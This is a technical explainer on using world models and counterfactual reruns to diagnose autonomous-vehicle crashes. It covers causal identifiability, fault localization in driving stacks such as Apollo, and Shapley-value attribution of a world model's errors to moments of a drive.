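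So over longer periods, the investigator has to hold fixed the causes of the other drivers' movements instead of the movements themselves, such as where each driver was heading, how attentive they were and how quickly they reacted. A traffic model that responds to the ego vehicle can produce new movements from these causes, but someone first has to infer the causes from the log. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking whether an inferred world is consistent with the recording, and leave reactive traffic to future work.

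### Reusing the random draws

A simulator represents such hidden causes partly through random draws. In the example from Seo and colleagues, changing only the starting noise determined whether two cars collided. If an investigator changes both the braking and the noise, they can't tell which change prevented the crash. The obvious remedy is to use the same draws in both rollouts.

*Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea to train software agents. It describes an environment with a structural causal model, which separates it into random quantities that the agent cannot influence, called the scenario, and fixed rules that turn the scenario and the agent's actions into outcomes. The method infers the scenario from a logged episode, then applies the same rules to it with different actions.

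The researchers tested the method on a version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. At every step each square had a 90% chance of looking empty whatever it contained, so the agent saw only fragments of the level. The researchers used episodes played by one policy to estimate how well another would do. When their model generated levels from scratch, many were impossible to solve and the estimates were poor. The error fell as the model used more of each logged episode to infer the level, and with all 50 steps the estimates were accurate.

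Sokoban was a favourable case, because the researchers supplied the true rules of the game and let the model see the hidden levels during training. Buesing and colleagues warn that poor inference can attribute to the agent an outcome that the environment caused, which makes the alternative actions look too good. Failing to infer that there was diesel on the road would be such a mistake.

If a failure happened inside a world model, the computer can store the random draws, so nobody has to infer them. In *Twin Rollouts*, Ma, Shi and Xu (2026) write each step as x_{k+1} = G_θ(x_{≤k}, a_k, ε_k), where x_{k+1} is the next frame, x_{≤k} the frames so far, a_k the action and ε_k all the randomness used in that step. They generate one rollout, change the actions from a chosen step onwards, and rerun the model with the same ε at each step. Any difference in a part of the scene that the new actions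 could not have affected is then a model error rather than a result of chance.

So far, Ma and colleagues have demonstrated this only in a small grid world. Their check for stray differences also stops working when the camera moves enough to alter the whole image, which tends to happen when a car takes a different path. A real drive has no stored random draws to reuse. An investigator could run the model many times with the recorded action, keep the draws whose rollouts match the log, and reuse those with the new action. But if only one rollout in ten contains a van, and its timing, speed and stopping place each match independently in one in ten of those, only one run in 10,000 matches the log.

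### Same data, different counterfactuals

A deeper problem would remain even with unlimited computing power. Suppose the log shows that the driver of the taxi ten metres behind braked 0.6 seconds after the car did. Engineers know from many other drives that such drivers take between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds to brake, with every value equally likely, whether the car in front brakes early or late. How long would this driver have taken if the car had braked earlier?

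In one model, each driver has a fixed reaction time, so the counterfactual reaction time is 0.6 seconds. If both vehicles brake equally hard from 50 km/h, the taxi stops 1.7 metres behind the car. In another model, drivers who react quickly to early braking react correspondingly slowly to late braking, and vice versa, so the counterfactual reaction time is 1.4 seconds and the taxi hits the car. The second model is odd, but it predicts exactly the same spread of reaction times as the first for both early and late braking. No collection of logs can distinguish the models, because no log records one driver responding to both early and late braking on the same occasion.

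*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves a general version of this. Let T_a be the function that turns a random draw into an outcome under action a. For an observed outcome y, reusing the draw gives the counterfactual

y′ = T_{a′}( T_a⁻¹(y) )

Suppose we shuffle the draws for a′ in a way that preserves their distribution, such as replacing u with 1 − u when u is uniform between 0 and 1. The model still assigns the right probability to every outcome under every action, but y′ changes. Both versions are perfectly accurate about everything anyone can observe, so greater accuracy cannot settle which is right. Stored draws, as in the method of Ma and colleagues, give the correct counterfactual for a drive that took place inside the model, but for a drive on a real road they give only the counterfactual implied by how the model labels its draws.

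In *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*, Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023) prove that the data do determine the counterfactual if a single hidden quantity affects the outcome and a higher value always pushes the outcome in the same direction. For example, if drivers who are slower in one situation are slower in all of them, the taxi driver keeps his place in the ranking and takes 0.6 seconds. But a real driver's response depends on attention, intention and what is in the mirror. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman show that with several hidden quantities, models can always fit the same data and still give different counterfactuals, unless their form is restricted. They propose estimating how large the difference could be in a given problem before relying on a learned model.

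The same ambiguity arises when the outcome is a choice among options. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) illustrates it with four abstract categories, which can stand here for four responses by the taxi driver.

| Response | Probability if the car brakes late | Probability if the car brakes early |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps speed | 25% | 0% |
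| Slows gently | 25% | 25% |
| Changes lane | 30% | 25% |
| Brakes hard | 20% | 50% |

A simulator can choose a response by drawing a number between 0 and 1, with each response assigned part of that range in the order of the table. If the driver slowed gently in the log, the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. With early braking, a number in that range selects changing lane. It would select braking hard if the programmer had listed the last two responses in the opposite order, so the counterfactual would depend on the order of the list.

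Oberst and Sontag consider the first answer unreasonable, because early braking made a lane change less likely and left gentle slowing as likely as before. They propose a condition called counterfactual stability, under which the outcome can switch only to an option whose probability grew by a larger factor than that of the observed one. The Gumbel-max model satisfies it. It gives every option j its own random number g_j, drawn from a bell-like curve with a long upper tail known as the Gumbel distribution, and picks the option with the highest total:

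Y = arg max_j [ log p_j + g_j ]

For a counterfactual, the simulator samples values of g_j that would have produced the observed choice, keeps them, and replaces the probabilities p_j with those for the new action. In the taxi example, the driver still slows gently with 77% probability, brakes hard with 23% probability, and never changes lane. This approach is more sensible than depending on the order of a list, but as Oberst and Sontag stress, no data can confirm it.

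They tried the model on simulated hospital patients with sepsis to examine a learned treatment policy. Standard estimates rated this policy above the one that had produced the data, although it was much worse. The counterfactuals were just as optimistic overall, but they also identified individual patients who had died and would supposedly have lived under the learned policy. In one case, the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's blood glucose was dangerously low. The learned model did not include glucose, so it predicted a quick discharge. An investigator cannot hold fixed a quantity that the model leaves out, but comparing an implausible counterfactual with the full record can reveal the omission.

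Another option is to assume nothing and report the full range of answers that fit the data. For the taxi driver, that range is useless because the chance that he would have braked hard could be anything from 0 to 100%. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that such bounds are often this wide and that the uncertainty compounds over several steps, so it adds two assumptions to narrow them. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) derives bounds under the Gumbel-max model for cases where the probabilities are also uncertain.

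### Using physics to narrow the answer

For the motion of the car itself, physics can supply some of the missing structure. *Counterfactual World Models* proposes carrying the surprise in the log over to the new action:

ẑ_{t+1}(a′) = z_{t+1} + μ(z_t, a′) − μ(z_t, a_t)

Here z_{t+1} is what was observed, μ is the world model's average prediction, and a_t is the action actually taken. The rule starts from the real outcome and adds only the predicted effect of changing the action. It works well over short intervals when the hidden disturbance acts as a separate force, like a current pushing a boat. On four simulated tasks, including a robot hand and a ball in a cup, the predictions explained 86–96% of the variation in the true counterfactuals, up from 38–46%.

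None of the tests involved road traffic, and the rule fails under several conditions that are common in crashes. It can fail when objects touch, so it can't be relied on to predict through a collision. It also fails on raw images, where the correction leaves a dark imprint and a blurred copy instead of moving the object, so a video model would first have to extract positions and speeds. Finally, it fails when the disturbance scales the effect of the action. *Counterfactual World Models* gives the example of braking on ice.

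The diesel in the van example does the same. Suppose the car brakes for the second half of a one-second interval and slows by 2 metres per second, but a model that assumes dry, level roads predicted 3.5. The investigator asks how much the car would have slowed if it had braked for the whole second. The model predicts 7, and the rule subtracts the same shortfall of 1.5 to give 5.5. If a steep downhill slope caused the shortfall, 5.5 is correct, because the slope pushes the car equally hard whether or not it brakes. If diesel caused it, the brakes work at four-sevenths of their normal strength for the whole second, and the correct figure is 4.

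The speeds at the start and end of the second are consistent with both explanations. A speed reading from just before the braking began could show which is right, because a coasting car would already have been gaining speed on the hill, while the diesel would have had no effect until the brakes came on.

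## Choosing what to change in order to find the cause

A counterfactual tests only the change the investigator chose to make, even if it preserves all the other relevant facts of the drive. In the van example, the investigator could make the car brake earlier, hold the van at the corner, repaint the van in a brighter colour, or correct the forecast the planner received. Each change tests a different suspected cause, and more than one may prevent the crash.

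### The but-for test

The usual criterion is the courts' "but for" test, under which something is a cause of the crash if the crash would not have happened without it. In the van example, the late braking, the van driver's decision to pull out and the car's speed all meet this criterion. Speed counts because at 40 km/h the car would have stopped more than four metres short of the van even with the same 1.5-second delay.

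The test usually finds more causes than anyone can use, so investigators need another rule for choosing among them. Feng and colleagues look for the smallest change to the surroundings, or to the driving system's settings, that prevents the accident. When they change the settings, they also require the car to approach the scene almost as it did in the recording. Otherwise the search could choose settings that keep the car from moving, which would prevent any accident without explaining its cause.

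The test can also miss causes when either of two faults would have been enough to cause the crash. Suppose the car had to start braking within 1.2 seconds of the van appearing to avoid hitting it, but perception did not report the van until 1.4 seconds. Suppose also that, even with an earlier report, the planner would not have braked until it detected the van stopping at 1.5 seconds, because it predicted that the van would clear the lane. If the investigator corrects only perception, the planner still waits until 1.5 seconds and the car hits the van at 29 km/h. If the investigator corrects only the planner, the planner still receives no report of the van before 1.4 seconds and the car hits the van at 24 km/h. The but-for test therefore identifies neither fault as a cause, even though correcting both would have prevented the crash.

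Comparing impact speeds instead of counting crashes does not solve the problem. Correcting only the planner lowers the speed by 5 km/h, while correcting only perception doesn't lower it, so an investigator comparing speeds would blame only the planner. The investigator has to test every combination of corrections, which takes four runs for two suspected components but 1,024 for ten. Shapley values can then divide the blame by averaging each component's effect over these combinations.

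*A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) lists finding the cause of a failure among the field's biggest challenges. A collision looks the same whether perception missed the vehicle ahead or a badly configured controller never applied the brakes. According to the review, current causal analysis tools look for the single most likely cause at a given moment, and searching for several independent faults remains future work.

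### Changing what the car did

Overriding the ego vehicle's action, as Zhang and colleagues did in CARLA, shows whether the car could have avoided the crash and, if so, until when. It doesn't show why the policy acted as it did, because the override replaces the policy's output.

The test becomes more informative if the policy chooses from a list of possible trajectories. *CRAFT* (2026) simulates the trajectories on such lists to train driving policies. During a closed-loop drive, it stores the candidate trajectories at each moment, along with the state of the car and its surroundings. It then simulates every candidate while nearby road users continue their current actions for a short time, and scores each candidate against the others. An investigator could use the same procedure after a crash. If the list contained a hard stop that would have prevented the crash, the policy ranked its options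 badly. Otherwise, the fault lies in the part of the policy that proposes trajectories.

Either way, the simulator has to evaluate manoeuvres that nobody carried out. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Counter-factual Safety in Automated Driving*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests whether world models can do this. Its benchmark uses the driving simulator MetaDrive. For each logged driving state, it tries the waypoints and speeds a planner could have chosen and records whether each would have been safe over the next few moments.

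The most dangerous error here is a false-safe judgement, in which the model rates a manoeuvre as safe when it would have ended badly. In a limited validation run, a world model trained only on positive examples still made many false-safe judgements, despite reaching a very low validation loss, which usually indicates successful training. The researchers' own model, NeSyWM, adds explicit risk variables and penalties for breaking driving rules, and learns to rank the candidates. Training with such penalties substantially reduced false-safe judgements on held-out data. In a larger run, the researchers trained NeSyWM and a baseline model on images from 194,470 short windows of driving.

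So a world model can score well on the usual measures and still mislead an investigator about what would have happened if the car had acted differently. For example, it might show that swerving around the van would have been safe when the car would have hit a cyclist.

### Changing what another road user did

An investigator can also keep the ego vehicle's policy the same and change how another road user behaved. Jing, Hao and colleagues (2026) do this in *CounterScene* to turn safe recorded scenes into dangerous ones. They reason that a scene often stays safe because one road user yields, waits or keeps a gap, so they look for that road user and remove the cautious behavior. Their world model generates positions on a map, not images.

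The method begins by comparing the ego vehicle's recorded path with that of every other road user. It finds where the two paths come closest, even if the two road users passed there at different times, and treats the midpoint as their conflict point. It then scores the danger that the road user's behaviour is holding back:

crossing paths: s = v_rel / (Δt + 0.5)

same direction: s = v_rel / (d_min + 1)

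Here v_rel is their relative speed in metres per second, Δt is the time between their arrivals in seconds, and d_min is the smallest distance between the paths in metres. If a cyclist and the ego vehicle cross the same point 1.5 seconds apart at a relative speed of 10 metres per second, the score is 5. The score falls to 2 if they cross 4.5 seconds apart. The method gives crossing conflicts priority over following ones and selects the road user with the highest score in the preferred group.

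A diffusion model then generates all road users' future paths together, starting from random noise and removing it in 100 steps. To represent interactions, the model links pairs of road users and describes each link by their relative position and speed, the time until they would collide, and their movements near the conflict point. These links influence the attention weight the network gives one road user when it generates another's path. A change in one driver's behavior should therefore mainly affect road users whose paths conflict with that driver's.

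While the model removes the noise, the method pushes the selected road user's path towards the conflict point, which takes away the safety margin in space. From halfway through the process, it also takes away the margin in time by shrinking the gap it aims for between the two arrivals:

Δt′ = |t_e − t_a| · (1 − p)

In this formula, t_e and t_a are the arrival times of the ego vehicle and the selected road user, and p is the share of the process completed. A gap of two seconds shrinks to one second at the halfway point, half a second at 75%, and zero at the end. The push is weak at first, while the path is taking shape, and grows stronger later. A penalty on abrupt changes in acceleration keeps the motion plausible. The method doesn't push the other road users, so they respond as the model has learned from real traffic.

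Jing and colleagues tested CounterScene on 100 scenes from nuScenes, with rollouts of up to ten seconds. They generated 16 rollouts of each scene and kept the most dangerous one, and they gave the competing methods the same number of attempts. The table compares CounterScene's results with those of three earlier scenario generators, averaged over horizons of 8 to 10 seconds. Displacement is the average distance between the generated and recorded paths.

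| Method | Collision rate | Displacement | Paths leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterScene | 22.7% | 1.88 m | 1.9% |
| STRIVE | 15.3% | 2.72 m | 0.8% |
| CCDiff | 12.3% | 2.09 m | 2.3% |
| CTG | 2.0% | 2.48 m | 0.2% |

Jing and colleagues treat CCDiff as the strongest competitor and report a rise from 12.3% to 22.7%, although STRIVE caused more collisions than CCDiff. Low displacement, which they count as realism, only shows that the new scene stayed close to the recorded one, and even a small change can be one that no real driver would make. On nuPlan, another dataset of recorded driving, CounterScene and CCDiff tied at 40.2% after seven seconds, and CCDiff caused more collisions at three and five seconds. CounterScene again had the lower displacement.

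A further test casts some doubt on whether the method finds the road user who matters. With the rest of the system unchanged, the method's choice led to collisions in 11.0% of the 100 scenes, compared with 10.0% for a randomly chosen road user and 8.0% for CCDiff's choice, which is based on time to collision. The method therefore produced a collision in only one more scene than random selection did. Its choice mainly reduced displacement from the recorded paths, which was 0.72 metres compared with 1.02 metres for random selection.

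CounterScene creates failures by changing safe scenes, but it doesn't explain failures that occurred. Its rollouts show that a scene could have ended in a collision if one road user had been less careful. They don't show how likely that was, because CounterScene kept the worst of 16 attempts. They also include no real crash against which to check a proposed cause. To explain a recorded crash, an investigator has to do the opposite and restore a missing safety margin, for example by having the van come out two seconds later.

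Feng and colleagues make small changes to other vehicles, which can lead them to a fault in the ego vehicle. In one type of accident, Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, collided with a slowly moving car. Raising that car's speed from 0.98 to 1.2 metres per second prevented the collision. A driver would hardly notice the difference, but Apollo was set to treat anything slower than 0.99 metres per second as stationary. Lowering that threshold to 0.5 metres per second also prevented the collision.

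### Changing how the scene looked

Changing how something looks may reveal that a policy misreads it, even if every road user moves as before. For example, the car that stopped for a red truck in a roundabout was driven by a research program called LAV. LAV has a network that estimates from a camera image how likely it is that the car should brake, and the car brakes if this estimate exceeds 0.1. The estimate is normally close to zero when there is no red light, but it stayed around 0.2 with the truck in view. When Feng and colleagues removed the truck, the car drove on.

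Removing the truck shows that it triggered the stop, but not that its colour did, because the removal also took away the truck's shape and revealed whatever was behind it. Repainting the truck blue would test the colour alone. The researchers' search can change a vehicle's colour or model, the fog and the height of the sun, but for this type of accident they report only removing the truck. Their explanation that the truck resembled a red light therefore remains an interpretation.

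An investigator can answer a question this narrow without a closed loop, by editing the single image that set off the braking and checking whether the estimate falls below 0.1. A generative world model could make the edit in real footage, but it might also alter other details. A sensible control is to repaint something irrelevant, such as a parked car at the edge of the picture. If that also stops the braking, the editing process is a more likely explanation than the colour.

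A change in appearance can also reveal a fault that has little to do with appearance. In another type of accident, an oddly shaped road led LAV to stop for a traffic light meant for a different direction. Turning that light green let the car continue. LAV had correctly recognised that the light was red but was wrong to obey it.

### Changing one module of the driving system

Replacing a module's output with the correct one, as Wan and colleagues do, requires a simulator that can supply the correct output. Feng and colleagues avoid that requirement by comparing the original drive with an almost identical one that has no accident, which their search of the surroundings has already produced. They look for where the modules' messages begin to differ between the two.

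The method treats each message as a tree of fields and calculates the share of fields that differ between the two runs, from 0 for identical messages to 1 for entirely different ones. Two runs never match exactly, so an algorithm looks for when the differences in each channel suddenly grow. The method then traces these jumps back through the modules from the control commands, following a link only if the earlier jump came at most three seconds before the later one. It takes the module with the earliest jump as the suspected cause and varies that module's settings until the accident no longer happens.

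Narrowing the search this way makes it practical. Apollo has 1,114 settings, of which 222 belong to planning, the largest of its four main modules. A search across all the modules found nothing within 12 hours. Feng and colleagues studied 144 simulated accidents of twelve types, and the full method identified a responsible setting for ten of those types. In the other two, the driving system lacked a feature that changing settings could not add, such as a way for a stopped car to avoid another car approaching from the side.

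Changing a setting can prevent an accident even if that setting was not the fault. The search stopped LAV from obeying the wrong traffic light by raising the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, which could make the car ignore a real red light unless the network is almost certain. Feng and colleagues ran 200 further tests, and the car completed more drives successfully with each changed setting than with the original. But those tests were slight variations on the original drives, so they reveal little about other junctions. The researchers say that an engineer still has to work out why the setting mattered, and that in a policy built as a single network, the method can identify only the object that triggered the accident.

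Other methods look for errors without running the drive again. *ACAV* uses the later part of a recording, which shows where the other vehicles actually went. At each dangerous moment, it checks whether the prediction module wrongly marked the other vehicle as one to ignore. It then checks whether the planned path avoided the predicted traffic but not the real traffic, which would mean the prediction was wrong. If the prediction and the planning were both sound, it checks whether the car followed its plan.

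In one recording, Apollo overtook a vehicle at a junction because it had failed to predict a second vehicle's path. It corrected the forecast and decided to yield too late, when it was less than 14 metres from the second vehicle and travelling at 39 km/h. ACAV found at least one such error, and often several, in 103 of 110 simulated accidents. But it reported a loss of control 103 times, so a reported loss of control does little to distinguish one accident from another. In 1,206 accidents caused by faults the researchers had inserted, ACAV correctly identified 96% of the prediction errors and 86% of the planning errors.

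*MoDitector* (2025) measures each module's errors against a standard designed for it, and also needs only a single run. Such checks have an advantage when faults are redundant. In the two-fault example, they could flag both perception's late report and the planner's wrong expectation, while the but-for test would identify neither as a cause. But they can also flag errors that made no difference, or a module that only passed on another's mistake.

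*Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li et al., 2026) describes HINT, a system that tries to separate such errors from the original fault. HINT uses language models to propose which module failed and to check each proposal against the recording. It then classifies each abnormal output as the source of the failure, a consequence of an earlier error, an attempt to compensate for one, or unrelated. After selecting a module, it compares what the design documents require with what the code does and ranks the suspicious parts of the code.

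In one example, a real Apollo bug, the car stayed behind an almost stationary vehicle although it had room to overtake, because the prediction module wrongly forecast that the other vehicle would get in the way. An engineer who knew only which module was at fault would still have had more than 29,000 lines of code to search. The fault was in a filter that discarded valid forecasts for nearby vehicles. On nine real bugs, HINT identified the right module in eight cases and ranked the faulty class (a unit of program code) among its top five candidates in seven.

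HINT still relies on a language model to judge the cause from one recording, without a rerun to confirm it. The researchers did use reruns to build their test cases. They replaced one function in Apollo with an older or faulty version, and kept the case only if the original passed the scenario and the altered version failed. This but-for test guarantees that correcting the one fault prevents the failure. HINT's accuracy on these cases therefore doesn't show how it would handle two faults that were each sufficient to cause the failure.

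### Scoring a diagnosis

Researchers who insert a fault know the cause and can score a diagnosis against it. For real failures, the closest substitute for a known cause is the repair that engineers eventually made. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) used these repairs to score diagnoses of 12 past incidents involving Volvo's driverless haulage trucks. Their system gives a short trouble report and the truck's recording to several language-model agents, which work separately and produce a ranked list of explanations.

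In one incident, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp that it was forbidden to drive over, and in some repeated runs it drove onto the ramp. The truck had briefly exceeded its speed limit, which switched off the search for undrivable ground and so hid the edge. The person who reported the problem had noticed the excess speed and blamed the speed control. A single language model given the same evidence followed the reporter's theory in all three of its explanations. Seegers and colleagues show such theories to only one of their analysts, and one of the others found the real mechanism.

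In 10 of the 12 incidents, the system named a file that the engineers had changed among its top three explanations. Two engineers who knew the repair judged whether any of the three explanations was right. One accepted an explanation in nine incidents and the other in four. Their agreement on individual ratings was 0.33, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In three incidents, the system pointed to the right file or module, but neither engineer accepted its account of what went wrong. Finding the right place in the code and expert judgment are therefore both imperfect measures of whether a diagnosis is correct.

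Diagnosing failures from video requires different labels. In *RISE*, Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026) provide some in a dataset called CounterDrive. They took single frames from real drives in nuScenes and NAVSIM, described an incident in words, and had a video model generate ten seconds of what might have followed. Experts removed clips with severe distortions or unreliable motion. They classified each remaining clip as normal, an incident caused by the ego vehicle, or an incident caused by someone else, and marked the first frame of any incident. For incidents caused by the ego vehicle, they also recorded what it should have done to avoid them. The dataset has 7,445 clips for training and 1,511 for testing.

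Lu and colleagues built the CounterDrive dataset for RISE, a planner that decides at each moment whether imagining more of the future is worth the computing time. Training on CounterDrive raised the planner's accuracy at recognising accidents in the test clips, based on its risk estimates, from 0.51 to 0.96. Some of that gain may come from learning what generated video looks like, because each training pair contains a generated incident and the real drive it started from. The scores also measure only whether the planner recognises danger, so they don't show whether it can identify the cause.

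Researchers could still use the labels to score a diagnostic method. The method would identify the first frame of the incident in each clip and who caused it, and researchers would compare both answers with the experts'. The frames are half a second apart, so the comparison could not detect a delay as short as the 0.3 seconds that mattered in the van example. It also could not test whether the method identifies the right module as the cause, because no driving policy controls the ego vehicle in a generated clip. Finally, the labels attribute each incident either to the ego vehicle or to someone else, so an expert labeling the van crash would have to choose between the driver who pulled out and the car that braked late, although the crash would not have happened without both.

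## Dividing the blame among the moments of a drive

A diagnosis can divide the blame among moments of the drive instead of parts of the car. When a world model gives a different result from reality, an investigator wants to know at which moments its errors caused the difference. Most errors are harmless, so finding the first wrong frame doesn't answer this. Counterfactual debugging, which Li and colleagues proposed for this purpose, reruns the drive with some moments taken from the real recording and the rest from the world model. Comparing many such mixtures shows how much each moment contributed to the difference.

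### The gap to be divided

The difference in the result is the transfer gap. For one recorded drive, Li and colleagues define it as

Δ = Y_env − E_wm[Y]

Here Y_env is the score of the recorded drive in the real environment, and E_wm[Y] is the average score of the same driving policy in the world model. The score can be any number that describes how a drive went, such as the speed at impact or the distance covered. If the score is distance, and a car waits at a red light in reality but drives 6 metres in the world model, the gap is 0 − 6 = −6 metres.

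The formal definition assumes a policy that is optimal in the world model, as if developers had trained it there and then found that it did worse on the road. But the calculation only requires that the same policy drive in both the world model and the real world.

The choice of score limits what the method can find. If the score is just success or failure and both runs fail, as in the robot example from the first section, the gap between their scores is zero, so the method has no blame to divide among the moments.

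### Mixing the record with the world model

To measure how much the error at one moment contributed, the method builds hybrid rollouts, in which the world model supplies some parts of the drive and the rest come from the record. It divides the drive into T time steps, or into longer chunks, and calls the set supplied by the world model the coalition. An empty coalition reproduces the recorded drive, and a coalition of all the steps gives an ordinary world-model rollout.

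A recorded step is usable only while the rollout is in the same state as the recording. If the imagined car has driven into the junction, a recorded image from the stop line no longer shows what its camera would see. Li and colleagues therefore apply this rule at each step t:

- If t is outside the coalition and s_t^z = s_t, reuse the recorded action, reward and next state.
- Otherwise, let the policy act, and take the reward and next state from the world model.

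Here s_t is the recorded state and s_t^z is the state the hybrid rollout reaches under coalition z. Once the rollout leaves the recorded drive, the world model generates every later step, including those outside the coalition, unless the rollout returns to a recorded state.

Because of this rule, the method needs only one drive, the policy, and a world model that can start from the drive's recorded states. It doesn't have to rerun the real environment, which would be impossible on a road.

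The rule does not work for camera images if it is applied literally. No generated frame matches a recorded one pixel for pixel, so the rollout could never return to the recording after the first imagined chunk. The result would then depend only on when the world model first started generating the images, and the investigator could never test what happens when real images return.

Li and colleagues loosen the test for this reason. With one world model, they put the recorded frame back regardless of what the rollout looks like by then. With another, they put it back only if the model's internal description of the scene is close enough to the recorded one. A looser test allows more mixtures but can also make the scene jump in ways that no camera could have filmed.

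### An example with three chunks

Suppose a recording has three chunks, and the car waits at a red light throughout, moving 0 metres. In the world model, the same policy drives 6 metres. The world model fades the red light in chunk 1. In chunk 2 it changes the faded light from red to green, though it would have kept a bright red light red. The world model's largest pixel error comes in chunk 3, where it smears a shopfront across the picture but adds no error to the light. For simplicity, the rollout counts as on the record as long as the car stands where the recorded car stood.

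| Chunks from the world model | What the light does | Distance driven |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays red | 0 m |
| 1 | Fades, then is red again | 0 m |
| 2 | Stays red | 0 m |
| 3 | Stays red | 0 m |
| 1 and 2 | Fades, then turns green | 6 m |
| 1 and 3 | Fades, then is red again | 0 m |
| 2 and 3 | Stays red | 0 m |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Fades, then turns green | 6 m |

When chunks 1 and 2 come from the world model, the car has pulled away by the start of chunk 3. The recorded images no longer apply, so the world model supplies chunk 3 as well, and the car covers the same 6 metres as in the full rollout.

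A but-for test gives different answers here depending on where it starts. If the investigator starts from the record and switches one chunk to the world model, the car never moves, so no chunk seems to matter. If the investigator starts from the full rollout and puts back the recorded version of either chunk 1 or chunk 2, the car stays at the line. Each of those chunks then seems responsible for the full 6-metre gap, so the blame adds up to 12 metres.

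Shapley values avoid this by averaging over all the starting points. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the chunks, and the share of chunk t is

φ_t = Σ_Z [ |Z|! (T − |Z| − 1)! / T! ] · [ f(Z ∪ {t}) − f(Z) ]

f(Z) = Y_env − Y_Z

The sum runs over every coalition Z that leaves out chunk t. |Z| is the number of chunks in Z, and Y_Z is the score of the hybrid rollout. The second bracket is the change in score from adding chunk t to Z, and the first is the weight of that change. If the chunks are switched to the world model one at a time in random order, the weight is the probability that the chunks in Z, and no others, come before chunk t.

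With three chunks, the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one and 1/3 for the coalition of two. Adding chunk 1 changes f by −6 if chunk 2 is already in the coalition and by 0 if it is not. Taking the coalitions in the order none, {2}, {3} and {2, 3}:

φ_1 = (1/3)·0 + (1/6)·(−6) + (1/6)·0 + (1/3)·(−6) = −3

The same calculation gives −3 for chunk 2 and 0 for chunk 3. The minus sign means only that the imagined car went farther than the real one, so the three shares have sizes of 3, 3 and 0 metres. The smeared shopfront gets no share, however many pixels it covers, because it doesn't affect how far the car goes.

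The shares always add up to the gap between the recorded drive and the full rollout. They can have opposite signs, for example if one error makes the car drive off and another makes it brake. An investigator can therefore rank the chunks by the size of their shares, regardless of sign, or put first the chunks whose shares have the same sign as the gap.

### What makes a division of blame causal

There are other ways to split 6 metres among three chunks, so the formula needs a justification. In *It Pays to Brag?* (2026), Doron-Arad and Mossel, who study how to credit intellectual work, set out the traditional one. It consists of four conditions:

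- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the total.
- **Nullity:** a player who never changes the result gets nothing.
- **Symmetry:** two players who always contribute equally get equal shares.
- **Additivity:** if we add two scores together, each player's share of the sum is the sum of its shares.

Only Shapley's formula meets all four. Doron-Arad and Mossel consider additivity harder to defend, because the two scores may depend on each other.

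These conditions concern the arithmetic of sharing and would apply equally to profits or citations. Li and colleagues want the shares to track causes, so they require four other properties:

- **Causal admissibility:** a step that does not cause the gap gets no share.
- **Causal power:** a step that causes the gap gets a share other than zero.
- **Causal normality:** a step gets a larger share if its error is more likely to affect the outcome.
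- **Causal effect scaling:** a step gets a larger share if its error affects the outcome more.

The formal versions of causal normality and effect scaling compare the same step in two different set-ups, not two steps of the same drive. Li and colleagues offer a proof that their shares, called counterfactual Shapley values, have all four properties.

Causal admissibility follows directly from nullity. Causal power may not hold, because a step can raise the result in some coalitions and lower it in others. Suppose a drive has two chunks and the recorded car does not move. The imagined car moves 3 metres if only chunk 1 comes from the world model, 6 metres if only chunk 2 does, and 3 metres if both do.

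Switching chunk 1 to the world model then adds 3 metres in one case and subtracts 3 in the other. Its share is (3 − 3)/2 = 0, even though it affected the result both times, and chunk 2 gets the whole gap of 3 metres.

To rule out such cancellation, the proof assumes that the shares of all the responsible steps have the same sign. The assumption holds in this example because only one share differs from zero, yet the effects still cancel. A share of zero is therefore not enough to show that a moment played no part in the failure. An investigator should also check whether switching that moment changed any individual rollout.

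### The red light that OmniDreams turned green

The three-chunk example simplifies the only driving case in the paper, in which Alpamayo 1.5 waited at a red light at night when it was given NuRec's images but drove off when it was given OmniDreams's. NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) describes Alpamayo 1.5 as an open model with 10 billion parameters that reasons step by step about a scene. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* presents its successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, which has 32 billion parameters.

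Li and colleagues ran the policy in AlpaSim with a single front camera. They treated NuRec as the real world and OmniDreams as the world model. NuRec can render a view from wherever the car goes, so they did not need a recorded frame from that exact position.

AlpaSim's score has no penalty for running a red light, so the researchers instead measured distance along the recorded path from 1 second to 7.45 seconds into the drive. In NuRec's images, the light stayed red until 5.5 seconds and was green by 6.7 seconds. The real light was about to change, but in OmniDreams's images it was green by 2 seconds, almost five seconds too early.

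Of ten runs with different random draws, the researchers chose the one with the largest gap, in which the car moved 0.10 metres with NuRec's images and 5.85 metres with OmniDreams's. They divided the period from 0.25 to 7.45 seconds into nine chunks of 0.8 seconds. Nine chunks can form 2⁹ = 512 coalitions, and the researchers simulated all of them, so the shares are exact for this run. This took about an hour of simulated driving.

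The chunk from 1.05 to 1.85 seconds ranked highest. To check this result, the researchers started from the full OmniDreams rollout and replaced the images in the top-ranked chunks with NuRec's, counting how many chunks they had to replace until the car moved no farther than it had with NuRec. Replacing the top chunk alone was enough. OmniDreams's light then got only as far as amber by the end, and the car did not move.

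They then repeated the repair with the chunks ranked by prediction error. Throughout the drive, OmniDreams repeatedly started from NuRec's frames and predicted the next 0.27 seconds, and the researchers averaged the pixel difference over each chunk. The chunk with the largest error ran from 5.05 to 5.85 seconds, three seconds after the imagined light had turned green. When they replaced that chunk with NuRec's images, the car still drove 4.79 metres. In this order, they had to replace six chunks to repair the drive.

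### Why the decisive chunk looked almost correct

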